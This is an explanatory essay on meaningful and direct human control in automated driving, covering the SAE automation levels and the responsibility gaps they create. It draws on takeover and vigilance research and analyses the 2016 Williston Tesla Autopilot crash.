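# Meaningful and direct human control in automated driving: over-delegation, under-delegation and responsibility

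## Automated driving and the question of who is in control

In automated driving, a vehicle's hardware and software do some or all of the driving, which includes steering, keeping speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens. The automation may run for a few minutes in a traffic jam or for a whole taxi ride across a city. Either way, some people designed the car, others approved it for road use, someone switched the automation on, and often someone is sitting behind the wheel. When such a car injures a person, it is not obvious which of these people, if any, had it under control.

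Philosophers and engineers discuss this problem in terms of *meaningful human control*, the relation between people and a system that makes it fair to hold those people responsible for what the system does. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio applied the idea to road traffic in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), a white paper for the Dutch road authority. He distinguishes it from *direct control*, which means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle oneself, or being in a position to do so at any moment. He argues that a person at the controls can lack meaningful control and that people who never touch the wheel can have it. On his account, meaningful control requires that the system respond to the relevant people's reasons (tracking) and that at least one person involved understand both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

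### What the person must do at each level

Most discussion of automated cars relies on a six-level scale published by SAE International, an association of engineers, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale divides the moment-to-moment work of driving between the driver and the automation. This work includes planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing where and when to travel. The scale also specifies who acts as the *fallback*, meaning who responds when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

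| Level | What the automation does | What the person must do | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing sustained; emergency braking may cut in for a moment | All the driving | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or regulates speed, but not both | The rest of the driving, and supervision | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and regulates speed | Watch the road, supervise, step in at once | The driver |
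| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, under set conditions | Be ready to take over on request | The person in the seat |
| 4, high automation | All the driving, under set conditions | Nothing while the automation is on | The automation |
| 5, full automation | All the driving, wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Nothing while the automation is on | The automation |

The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* draws the main dividing line between levels up to 2, where "you're driving", and levels 3 and above, where you are not. At level 3, though, you will have to drive if prompted, to keep the journey safe.

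Level 2 is the first level at which intuition about who is driving becomes unreliable. The car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, so the person may do very little steering or pedal work. But the automation recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, and the person has to notice and respond to the rest. Someone who supervises a level 2 feature is therefore still fully the driver under the scale.

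At level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay receptive to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. If the automation meets a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. The person must also react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. At level 4 the automation can bring the car to a minimal risk condition without the person's help. This is a stable stop, such as parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. The person in the driver's seat is therefore a passenger while the automation is driving, and may sleep.

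A level means little without its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which the maker designed the feature. One feature may work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, and another only inside a military base, by daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have counted as level 4 for decades, whereas a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A higher level therefore does not mean better technology or a safer car. Features at levels 3 and 4 must also prevent their own operation outside their design domain. At level 2 the driver decides when to switch the automation on, which leaves considerable room for misjudgement.

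The levels apply to individual features rather than to whole cars. One vehicle may offer level 2 assistance on the motorway, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking, so the same person may go from driver to fallback user to passenger and back in a single trip.

A car's level of automation is assigned by its manufacturer, not measured, and records what the manufacturer intends the person and the automation to do. A driver who neglects the road is therefore still the driver, and someone who improperly falls asleep in a level 3 car is still what SAE International calls the "fallback-ready user". This is reasonable, because the classification would be useless if a car's level changed whenever its occupant fell asleep. But the level doesn't show whether a person was able to perform the role they were given.

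The engineers behind the scale saw part of this difficulty. They strongly discourage the word "control", because lawyers, engineers and ordinary speakers mean different things by it, and they prefer to say who performs the driving task. They add that the roles in their scheme are technical, not legal. After a crash, it is often easy to establish who performed the task, but this doesn't settle who ought to answer for it, and that question is hard to discuss without the word "control".

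### What is on the road in late 2026

Private owners mostly know supervised automation. The best-known early example is Tesla's Autopilot, which was in use during a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026), a consumer guide and therefore a weak source, describes conditional automation (level 3) as stalling among consumers while level 4 taxis spread through large cities.

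The evidence on taxis is much firmer. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 cities. At the end of October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five American markets within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The service grows by adding territory because its area of operation is part of its operational design domain.

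Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used ride counts published by California's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles carried no passenger. A Waymo taxi therefore has nobody on board for much of its working day, and any person in control of it during that time must be outside the vehicle.

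SAE International distinguishes two jobs that people might do remotely. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time, while a remote assistant only gives information or advice when the automation meets a situation it cannot manage. Suppose a driverless car stops in front of an object that seems too big to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees what looks like an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The automation does all the driving, and the assistant has no wheel or pedals and does not count as a driver. But the car went forward because of the assistant's judgement, so if the bag turns out not to be empty, it would be odd to say that the assistant had no control over what followed.

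### A phrase from the weapons debate

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists the main objections to such weapons. The first is that robots of the near future will not be able to draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. The second is that letting a machine decide over a human life is wrong in principle, however good the machine. The third is that when a robot commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be impossible to hold any soldier or commander responsible.

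Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, summed up these worries in the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the wording. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

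The word "meaningful" matters because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on causes the shot but has neither the information nor the options that would make the decision theirs. Beyond such clear cases, people agreed on little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Roorda, who holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures suffice and that careful planning beforehand already amounts to control. Others, including O'Connell and Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Diplomats had a principle, but nobody had a theory of what it meant or what engineers should build to satisfy it.

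Almost the same disagreement arises over automated driving. The question is whether the people who designed the car and chose where it may drive can exercise control through their planning, or whether somebody has to be on hand at the moment of danger.

### The white paper and its three options

Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the Netherlands' national roads and waterways, commissioned Delft University of Technology to write about the ethics of automated driving as a basis for policy discussion. At the time, much of the public debate was about dilemmas, such as whether a car that cannot avoid a crash should hit an old pedestrian or a young one. Santoni de Sio thought this was a poor place to start, because the dilemmas presuppose one distant future in which fully autonomous cars drive in mixed traffic and somebody is free to choose their programming. It was still undecided which future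 to build.

He drew on the weapons debate instead. Cars are not designed to kill, but they do kill by accident, and he held that two of the objections to military robots arguably apply to them. The first is that it may be wrong to give a machine full control over a potentially lethal activity, and the second is that there may be no one to hold responsible afterwards. The second objection seems to apply better to cars. Much of the horror at letting a machine decide who lives or dies concerns deliberate killing, and a car has no target. A lack of responsibility is just as troubling after a crash as after an air strike, and crashes are far more common in ordinary citizens' lives.

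The white paper then sets out three ways in which automation might develop, and asks of each whether people could keep meaningful control.

He begins with *partial automation*, a term he uses more broadly than SAE International does. It covers both level 2 assistance and a car that drives itself entirely on well-marked, well-mapped motorways but leaves all other roads to its owner. He prefers the second arrangement, in which the owner is responsible while driving, and the designers of the vehicle and the road are responsible while the automation drives. He is much less comfortable with having the automation steer and brake while the driver stands ready to intervene. Drivers may then trust the automation too much and fail to step in (over-delegation), or trust it too little and keep a task it would do more safely (under-delegation).

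*Supervised automation* is based on small driverless pods, such as the "WEpods" then on trial in the Netherlands, which ran at low speed on tracks away from other traffic. A human supervisor, possibly in a remote control room, watches them continuously. Santoni de Sio sees an advantage in having trained professionals do the human part of the work, free from time pressure and emotion. That looks optimistic, because a supervisor who has to stop a pod before it hits a cyclist has no more time than a driver would. Santoni de Sio also accepts that bringing such pods into general use would mean substantially redesigning cities.

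*Full automation* removes the human driver from the loop, as Google proposed with the project that later became Waymo. He thinks meaningful control could survive this but would be very difficult to keep. The cars would have to learn on public roads for a long time, which he likens to selling untested medicines. No test programme could cover every circumstance. The cars would also share the street with people who bend the rules and communicate by gesture, and the researcher Mary Cummings had told the US Senate that the automated vehicles of the day could not follow a police officer's directions.

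He expected that for the next 10 to 15 years automated driving would keep a human driver or supervisor in the loop in some way and would be limited to specific operating conditions. Ten years later, he is right about the conditions, since even the largest driverless taxi service operates only within a defined area. It is less clear that he is right about the human, because driverless taxis fit the forecast only if a remote assistant who answers occasional queries counts as a supervisor. Such an assistant does far less than the continuous monitoring he described.

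### Four things "responsible" can mean

People who ask who was responsible for a crash may want quite different things: an explanation, an apology, a conviction or a cheque. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, separates several senses of the word. He was rapporteur of the expert group that wrote the Commission's report. Four of the senses matter most here:

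- *Obligation* is what a person or organisation has to see to in advance, such as a maker's duty to design a safe car.
- *Accountability* is the duty to explain afterwards what happened and what part one had in it.
- *Culpability* is being fairly open to blame, whether moral or legal.
- *Liability* is having to compensate the victims.

The group also includes virtue as a sense of responsibility, meaning the ability and motivation to meet one's obligations. Different people can be responsible in different senses, and in some senses nobody may be. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective part although no one in the company behaved badly. Blame requires more, since criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a person in the driver's seat may have had none of these. When harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible, or nobody was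 able and motivated to prevent it, philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap*. An insurance payment does not close it, because there may still be nobody who can explain to the victims what happened or who can fairly be blamed.

In a hypothetical case, a level 3 car is driving itself in a motorway jam. When the traffic clears, the automation reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for and issues a takeover request, but the driver has fallen asleep. The car brakes to a halt in its lane, as some designs do, and a motorcyclist runs into the back of it. The driver was supposed to take over when requested. The engineers had chosen how long the warning would last and what the car would do if nobody responded, and a regulator had approved the car for motorway use on those terms. The case raises the question of who is in control when an automated car does harm, and in what sense.

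## Direct control: operating the vehicle oneself

The person driving a car is the one who most obviously controls it. The definition of direct control covers both actually steering, braking or accelerating and being able to do so at any moment. A driver can have the second kind of control for hours without doing anything, for example while supervising partial automation on an empty motorway with their hands resting on the wheel.

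Because direct control must be available "at any moment", some people with a steering wheel in front of them do not have it. SAE International expects a car with conditional automation (level 3) to hand over the driving when the person asks, so that person has direct control even while the automation drives. A level 4 car may have a wheel and pedals and still delay the handover. In a fast convoy with very small gaps between the vehicles, for example, the automation may leave the convoy first, because people may not be able to drive safely that close together. Until the handover, the person in the driver's seat has no direct control.

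The definition does not require the person to be attentive or skilled. A driver who is reading messages still has direct control, because the pedals are within reach and would respond. SAE International kept its similar rule about inattentive drivers when it revised its standard in September 2026. Leaving out attention and skill makes direct control fairly easy to establish, but also makes it a limited notion. Santoni de Sio points out that someone may be in a position to influence what happens and yet lack the capacity or motivation to direct it the right way.

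### One trip at three levels

In 1985, the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels that engineers and psychologists still use. Suppose a woman in Delft has a hospital appointment in Rotterdam at nine on a wet morning. Before leaving, she makes *strategic* decisions to drive instead of taking the train, set off at eight and use the motorway. On the motorway, she makes *tactical* decisions about how to manoeuvre in traffic, such as pulling out to pass a lorry, then slowing down and leaving a larger gap because of the spray. At the *operational* level, she constantly makes small steering corrections to stay in her lane, and she brakes almost before she has noticed a van cutting in.

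The levels differ in how much time they allow. *Real-life study of the accuracy of tools for assessing fitness to drive*, a protocol for testing people after a brain injury, gives milliseconds for operational actions, seconds for tactical ones, and minutes or hours for strategic ones. The higher levels also constrain the lower ones. *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies*, which concerns drivers with mild brain injuries, describes manoeuvres as derived from the goals the driver set before the trip. If the woman had left at half past eight, she would probably have overtaken more and kept smaller gaps. A crash at ten to nine might then be partly due to a decision she made at breakfast.

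Direct control belongs to the operational level, since tactical decisions affect the car's movement only once someone or something works the steering, brakes and accelerator. In an ordinary car, the same person usually does the work at all three levels. Automation divides this work between people and the system, and SAE International assigns all the operational and tactical work to the system from level 3 of its automation scale upwards. People still make most strategic decisions, although a taxi fleet may also automate timing, routes and even the choice of destination, for purposes set by whoever dispatches the cars.

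### Treaties and safety engineering

The two main international treaties on road traffic, signed in Geneva in 1949 and Vienna in 1968, assume direct control. They require every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. The Vienna treaty adds that drivers must always be in a position to perform the manoeuvres required of them, which is close to the second half of the definition above. Its drafters did not have automated cars in mind, but later amendments allow for such cars.

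Both treaties also cover people who lead animals along a road, but require them to *guide* their animals, not to control them. A herdsman can't steer each cow, and the drafters evidently did not expect him to. Traffic law thus already recognised in 1949 that a person could be answerable for something on the road that moved partly on its own initiative.

Engineers use a related idea called *controllability*, which comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under the standard, engineers rate each dangerous malfunction on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and its controllability, meaning how likely the people involved are to avert the harm by reacting in time. A malfunction counts as "simply controllable" if at least 99 per cent of drivers could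 cope with it, and falls into the least controllable class if fewer than 90 per cent could. Nearly any driver can handle a radio that suddenly blares, but few could handle an airbag that goes off at motorway speed. The standard places stricter requirements on the maker for malfunctions that are harder to control.

Unlike the treaties' notion, controllability is a prediction about drivers in general rather than a finding about the person who was in the car, and it includes what other road users could do, such as a pedestrian jumping clear. But it is still about people reacting on the spot. When a car has no driver, its engineers can no longer count on a driver's reaction, so a malfunction that used to be controllable may become uncontrollable, and the maker has to do more to prevent it. The standard thus moves some of the burden of prevention from the driver to the maker as direct control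 disappears, but it doesn't settle who is to blame after a crash.

### Why direct control seems the natural test

A car has one driver's seat, so asking who was at the wheel normally yields a single name, which is convenient for police, insurers and victims. Witnesses can usually see who was driving, and the car's data recorder can show when the driver braked. Little more is needed for some legal purposes. Santoni de Sio notes that some kinds of liability for damage require only fairly simple causal control over events.

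In ordinary cars the test also tends to give the right answer, largely because of what normally comes with direct control. The woman driving to Rotterdam can see the road, knows roughly how her car responds, has chosen her own speed and has been paying attention for the past half hour. If she hits someone, it seems fair to ask her why, because she had the means to avoid it. Her hands on the wheel are good evidence of all this, but they don't themselves make it fair to blame her.

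Even without automation, a driver can have direct control of a car but not meaningful control. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, got up in his sleep, drove about 14 miles to the home of his wife's parents and killed his mother-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. Parks had direct control because he steered and braked the whole way, but he was not aware of what he was doing.

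### The ideal of direct control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) also discuss the Parks case in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, where they question how much direct control matters. They argue that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear machines. This kind of control is more demanding than direct control as defined here because it includes awareness, so Parks could drive without having it.

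In ordinary action, people delegate most of what they do to processes they don't attend to. Someone learning tennis watches the racket, while a good player no longer needs to. Adults walk without minding their steps, and many people type their PIN without thinking of the digits. In these cases people pay less attention because they have become better at the task, so they have more control over it even though they consciously direct less of it.

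This sounds paradoxical only if control is an activity. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio hold that control is a capacity, and that the activity of controlling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. To show that the activity is not sufficient, they imagine a security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night and learns in the morning that thieves got in from underneath. She was busy controlling but had no real control. To show that the activity is not necessary, they use the example of lights in an office corridor that turn on when somebody walks in. Nobody flips the switch any more, but the staff still have control of the lights. They may have more control than before, since the lights no longer stay on when somebody is too lazy or forgetful to turn them off.

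They argue that people's overall control of the system to which they have delegated the task is what matters. The department's members still have control of the automatic lights, even without an off switch, if they voted for them and can vote to remove them. But if the university's administrators imposed the lights and the staff have no say, the staff lack control even if the lights suit them well.

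The example helps to separate control from operation, but it is an easy case because failed lights hurt nobody and can wait until the next meeting. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio recognize this difficulty when they discuss military drones. They argue that a political leader who approves autonomous drones that nobody can shut down may be responsible for what the drones do, but no longer controls them. A car is more like the drones than the lights, because it can hit a pedestrian before any meeting could stop it. Their argument therefore shows that people can stop operating a machine and still control it, but not that they have kept enough control over any particular car.

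Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio prefer direct conscious control when the routines that guide behaviour may conflict with a person's general goals, or when outsiders may take over and turn the behaviour against that person's interests. In cars, automation may keep to the speed limit on a slip road where the driver needs to accelerate to merge safely, or a hacker may get into its software. They also concede that commercial pressure can lead people to delegate even when the machine does not do the job better. A carmaker, for example, may sell an automated feature before it drives better than its customers do.

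### Control at any level

If direct control is too narrow, a person could count as in control whenever the vehicle responds to their decisions at *any* of Michon's levels. The woman from Delft would then still control a car that drives her to Rotterdam by itself, because it goes where and when she decided. Philosophers who defend meaningful human control object to this test for two reasons.

First, it counts people as in control even when they have very little influence over the car. Someone who enters a destination has made a strategic decision, but the car carries it out by a process they may neither understand nor be able to influence. The car could frighten three cyclists and still arrive on time, exactly as the person planned. Calling this control is unjust, and it is also dangerous because everyone may assume that somebody is keeping the car safe when nobody is.

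Second, the test does not distinguish between human and artificial controllers. If control only requires that the car's movements correspond to somebody's or something's operations, then the software has operational control as long as the wheels do what it computes. Engineers can sensibly talk this way, but software cannot deserve blame or owe anyone an explanation, so identifying it as the controller does not identify anyone to hold responsible.

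Michon's model describes the work of driving rather than who is to blame, so neither complaint counts against it as psychology. A supporter of the test could answer the second complaint by stipulating that only humans count as controllers. But in a driverless taxi, this may make the passenger who chose the destination the most obvious controller, which brings back the first complaint. Defenders of meaningful human control instead ask whose reasons the vehicle responds to, however close to or distant from the manoeuvre those reasons are.

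### A taxi, a driving lesson and a rover on Mars

A passenger in an ordinary taxi makes strategic decisions, such as choosing the destination and perhaps the route, and may even ask the driver to slow down. But the driver can ignore the passenger, who has no pedals and could grab the wheel but is not in a position to steer. The passenger therefore has no direct control, which fits the usual view that the driver is responsible for the driving. However, a passenger who offers the driver double the fare to run red lights seems to share the blame for a resulting crash, despite not having operated anything.

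Some driverless vehicles give passengers an emergency stop lever. According to SAE International, a passenger who pulls such a lever is demanding a stop, and the automation then either brings the car to a stable stop, on the hard shoulder if there is one, or halts it in its path. The passenger decides that the car will stop, but not where or how hard it brakes, so the lever gives at most a small part of direct control.

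In a driving lesson, the learner steers and works the pedals while the instructor has a second brake pedal. Both have direct control, the learner by driving and the instructor mainly by being in a position to brake, so direct control doesn't single out one person. If the learner drives into a cyclist, most people would look first to the instructor when assigning responsibility, even though the instructor touched none of the controls. Direct control can't explain this, since the learner had more of it. The instructor knows what mistakes learners make, chose a road suited to this learner and accepted the job of stepping in.

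The instructor is in a similar position to a driver supervising partial automation, since both watch someone or something else drive and must intervene when it errs. But an instructor has trained for this task, can talk to the learner and can often tell from the learner's face that a mistake is coming. An owner who switches on a lane-keeping feature may have none of these advantages, although they have a steering wheel as well as a brake.

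Operators on Earth cannot directly control a rover on Mars, because radio signals take about 14 minutes to get there when the planets are a moderate distance apart. If they tried to steer it live, an image of a rock would take 14 minutes to reach them, and their command to stop would take another 14 minutes to reach the rover. In those 28 minutes, a rover moving at 4 centimetres a second would travel about 67 metres. Shorter delays cause the same problem on Earth, where a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in half a second. Whether a remote driver has direct control therefore depends partly on the quality of the connection.

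The rover's operators do not have direct control, because they can never brake it immediately. Yet the rover still seems to be under their control. They study the ground, choose a route, set the conditions under which the rover must halt and let its software avoid rocks. If it gets stuck in sand that the previous day's pictures clearly showed, they are the ones who have to explain why they sent it there.

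## Why a person in the driver's seat may not be in control

The operators of a Mars rover seem to control it although they cannot brake it. A driver who supervises partial automation may be in the opposite position, with a working brake pedal underfoot and little real control over what the car does. The reasoning of Santoni de Sio about such drivers amounts to a short argument, which can go by the name of the argument from presence:

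1. A person has the kind of control that makes it fair to hold them responsible for what a car does only if they can influence the parts of the process that matter, have enough information and options to use that influence well, and have the capacity and motivation to respond as the situation requires.
2. Someone can sit at a working steering wheel and pedals and lack any of these things.
3. So sitting at working controls is not enough for the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible.

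The conclusion follows, but on its own it isn't very surprising, since the case of a sleepwalker at the wheel already proves it. The more interesting question is whether partial automation regularly puts ordinary, sober, awake people in this position. That depends on evidence about drivers, which is better for some parts of the second premise than for others.

The first premise must also be limited to control at the moment of danger, because someone who lacks control then may still be responsible because of control they had earlier. A drunk driver lacks the capacity to respond well, but almost nobody thinks this excuses them, because they chose to drink and then drive.

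### Influence, information and options

A supervising driver seems least likely to lack influence, because the brake pedal normally overrides the automation. But in one simulator experiment, a partially automated car's emergency braking activated for no good reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers could not override it.

More often, drivers can operate the car but cannot influence the earlier decisions that determine how much depends on them. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian. According to *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020), the automation detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and calculated 1.3 seconds before it that the car needed to brake. But the test set-up had emergency braking disabled and no way to alert the driver. The driver, who was distracted, could have braked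 but had no influence over the settings that made them the only safeguard.

A more common problem is that a supervising driver can see the road but often can't tell what the automation has recognised. A car that has detected a stationary lorry and is about to brake may at first behave exactly like one that hasn't. The driver has to guess which is the case, and by the time the difference is obvious, there may be few options left.

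DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to identify situations in which a car's automation would predictably fail. She then compared how they responded to these failures and to ones that nobody could have foreseen, such as a mechanical fault. Before the predictable failures, the drivers changed how they monitored the road and the car, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. The sample is small, and most car owners never get such training, but the result suggests that a driver's control depends partly on what they have been told about the car.

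Drivers also notice some kinds of events more readily than others. In two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 participants, people supervising automation reacted quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car in front, but they often missed failures of the automation itself. The only visible sign of such a failure may be that the car continues as before.

### Staying alert

Partial automation demands a lot of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Calvert and colleagues review research on drivers whose only job is to monitor. The task is so undemanding that their ability to perform it drops for a time. They become less aware of their surroundings, and when something does happen they react late and sometimes incoherently. The researchers stress that this comes from how human attention works and is not purely the driver's choice.

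Much of the evidence comes from other fields. A meta-analysis of 18 studies of process control, supervisory control and aviation found that the more a system automated, the less aware its operators were of the situation and the worse they coped when it failed. Cars are different from control rooms and cockpits. A driver on a busy road has more to look at than someone watching dials, but pilots have far more training than drivers and often have more time to sort out a problem.

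Better automation can make this worse. When a feature makes a mistake once a year instead of every few minutes, the person supervising it gets almost no practice at stepping in and has good reason to relax. In the two simulator experiments above, participants had to step in about once every three minutes. The owner of a good system steps in much less often, so real drivers may well do worse than the participants did.

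Making drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel does not always prevent crashes. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) report three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, and then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle.

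This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the argument from presence. These drivers had direct control, could see the danger and had been warned that the car might not handle everything, but they did not understand at that moment that they had to act. After half an hour of faultless driving, they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, despite the instructions. However, most of the drivers did not crash, which is some evidence against the argument.

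### How long a takeover takes

Even a driver who realises they must act needs time to do it. In another test from the simulator experiment on false braking, the automation reached its limits in a bend, and none of the 32 drivers kept the situation safe. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to get their hands back on the wheel. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels between 39 and 58 metres in that time.

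That failure was sudden. Drivers who get a warning have an easier task, but they may still be slow to take over. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Releases Final Findings on Fatal Tesla Collision* reports that, in the debate after the fatal Florida crash of 2016, Consumer Reports cited research in which drivers needed between three and 17 seconds to regain control after an alert. The figure is old and secondhand, but it suggests that a ten-second warning would be more than enough for some drivers and too short for others. A more recent statistical model, which accounts for variation both between drivers and in the same driver over time, predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. An average takeover time therefore doesn't establish that any particular driver could have taken over.

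Santoni de Sio points out that a driver may be willing to take over, and do so when asked, but still be unable to drive properly because they have had no time to work out what is happening around them. This driver has direct control as soon as they grip the wheel, but gains meaningful control only later, if at all.

More encouragingly, in a test of hands-free partial automation in real traffic, attentive drivers corrected sudden steering errors that made the car drift out of its lane, including errors that the system did not detect or warn them about. So people can supervise these cars for at least some failures if they are paying attention, but research on vigilance suggests that they will not stay attentive.

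### Does motivation belong in the argument?

Santoni de Sio includes motivation because a sensible division of labour between driver and car is useless if the driver ignores it, for example by using the automation where the maker advises against it. Keeping the car safe requires someone who is motivated to watch the road.

But lack of motivation is a poor excuse, since a driver who could have watched the road and didn't bother seems more blameworthy than one who tried and failed. People want control to ensure both that somebody reliably prevents accidents and that somebody can fairly be blamed when one happens, and the first premise conflates these aims. An unmotivated driver doesn't reliably prevent accidents but can still fairly be blamed for them. The argument is stronger where the design itself reduces motivation, because the driver's task is dull and they learn over many trips that nothing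 happens if they neglect it.

### The crash at Williston

Writers on this subject discuss the fatal Florida crash of 2016 more than any other case, and its record is unusually detailed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, published its final account in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

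On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Tesla Model S east along US Highway 27A near Williston. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his side of the road. Neither he nor the car braked, and the Tesla hit the lorry's trailer at 74 miles an hour and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed him.

Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, was keeping the car in its lane and at its set speed. Tesla had not designed the system to identify traffic crossing the car's path, so it neither slowed down nor gave a warning. At the time, none of the manufacturers that regulators asked had designed their emergency braking for such collisions. The investigators found no sensor fault, although Calvert and colleagues suggest that an impaired sensor caused the problem.

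The trip had lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. The second, louder chime never sounded, so he presumably touched the wheel each time. His last input, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles an hour, when the limit was 65.

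The Tesla driver had time to react. The road dips after a crest, and from there the two drivers could have seen each other from about 345 metres away, or for up to 10.4 seconds at the Tesla's speed. The investigators found no sign of alcohol, drugs or fatigue, and no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, although crash damage left this last point uncertain for two devices. They concluded that he was not paying attention but could not determine why.

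The NTSB named two probable causes: the lorry driver failed to give way, and the car driver relied too much on the automation and did not react. It also found that the automation's design contributed, by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance ruled out. According to the manual, Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, was for highways with entry and exit ramps. US 27A has junctions and private driveways, but the software still let him switch the system on.

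The argument from presence is at least partly right about this driver. His brakes worked, so he had influence over the car's speed, and ten seconds gave him options. The lorry was in plain view. He may not have known that Autopilot could not detect it. The investigators concluded only that he either did not know of the manual's warnings or did not heed them. His capacity to respond is hardest to judge. Research on vigilance makes it likely that 37 minutes of supervision had dulled his attention, but he may simply have been doing something else.

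Calvert and colleagues are more confident. They examined Williston, the Uber crash and a Tesla's collision with a parked police car in California in May 2018, and concluded that none of the three vehicles was under meaningful human control. They argue that the gap in control appears when one asks whether the driver could do what the system required. Asking only who was operating the car misses it, because either the automation is driving or it can hand the task back, whether or not the driver is ready.

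They are too quick to infer, from the fact that no driver made a suitable evasive manoeuvre, that the drivers' capacity to monitor was insufficient. People often fail to do things they are able to do. Three crashes also can't show how often supervision succeeds, because nobody investigates the journeys on which a driver brakes in time. The argument has to rest on the general evidence on vigilance and takeovers, which supports a claim about what to expect of drivers in this role more firmly than a claim about this man.

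### Two aims, and a car that served one of them

Philosophers who developed the theory of meaningful human control instead ask which of the driver's reasons the car responded to. This analysis depends less on what was going on in his mind.

Some of a driver's reasons are more immediate than others. Someone turns the wheel to the right to leave the motorway, and leaves the motorway to get home. Tesla had designed the Model S to respond well to the most immediate reasons. The car would have slowed down if the driver had pressed the brake, and changed direction if he had turned the wheel. Judged only by its ability to respond to such commands, the car was under his control.

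But he wanted both to hand over the operation of the car, as his long periods without touching the wheel suggest, and to reach his destination safely. These aims are compatible only as long as somebody or something is looking after his safety. On US 27A he had stopped doing so, and Autopilot could not do it because it did not detect the lorry. The car also could not detect that he was not ready to intervene, so it could not keep him safe in some other way, such as by slowing down and stopping at the roadside.

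On this analysis, bringing the car further under human control might require its makers to automate more of the driving, or at least automate it better, so that the car also responds to the driver's wish to arrive alive. Returning manual control to the driver is another way to increase human control.

Autopilot was designed to stop the car in its lane, with the hazard lights flashing, if a driver ignored every warning. The philosophers describe the driver as failing to react to the car's repeated requests to stay alert, and they suggest that it should have stopped when he didn't. But the stopping procedure never started because he seems to have answered each round of warnings by touching the wheel, which was all the system measured. As the NTSB observed, driving is a visual task, and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking, so an inattentive driver could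 pass the test. This correction arguably strengthens the philosophers' analysis, because it shows that Tesla had foreseen that a driver might stop watching but had chosen a poor way to detect it.

### "He could have braked"

The natural objection is that none of this matters, because the driver could have braked and was therefore in control. He was healthy, sober and licensed, his brakes worked, the lorry was visible for up to ten seconds, and he had received seven warnings to hold the wheel. If he had braked, he would probably be alive.

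Defenders of meaningful human control accept that the driver could have braked, in the sense that the brakes would have worked if he had used them. They reply that this would settle the matter for an old-fashioned car, which he would have been driving constantly, but not for one whose maker expects him to do almost nothing for half an hour and then act within seconds. "Could have braked" may mean that the pedal worked and he had the strength and skill to press it, or that a person in his state at that moment was in a position to notice the lorry and respond. The objection establishes the first, but responsibility seems to require something closer to the second.

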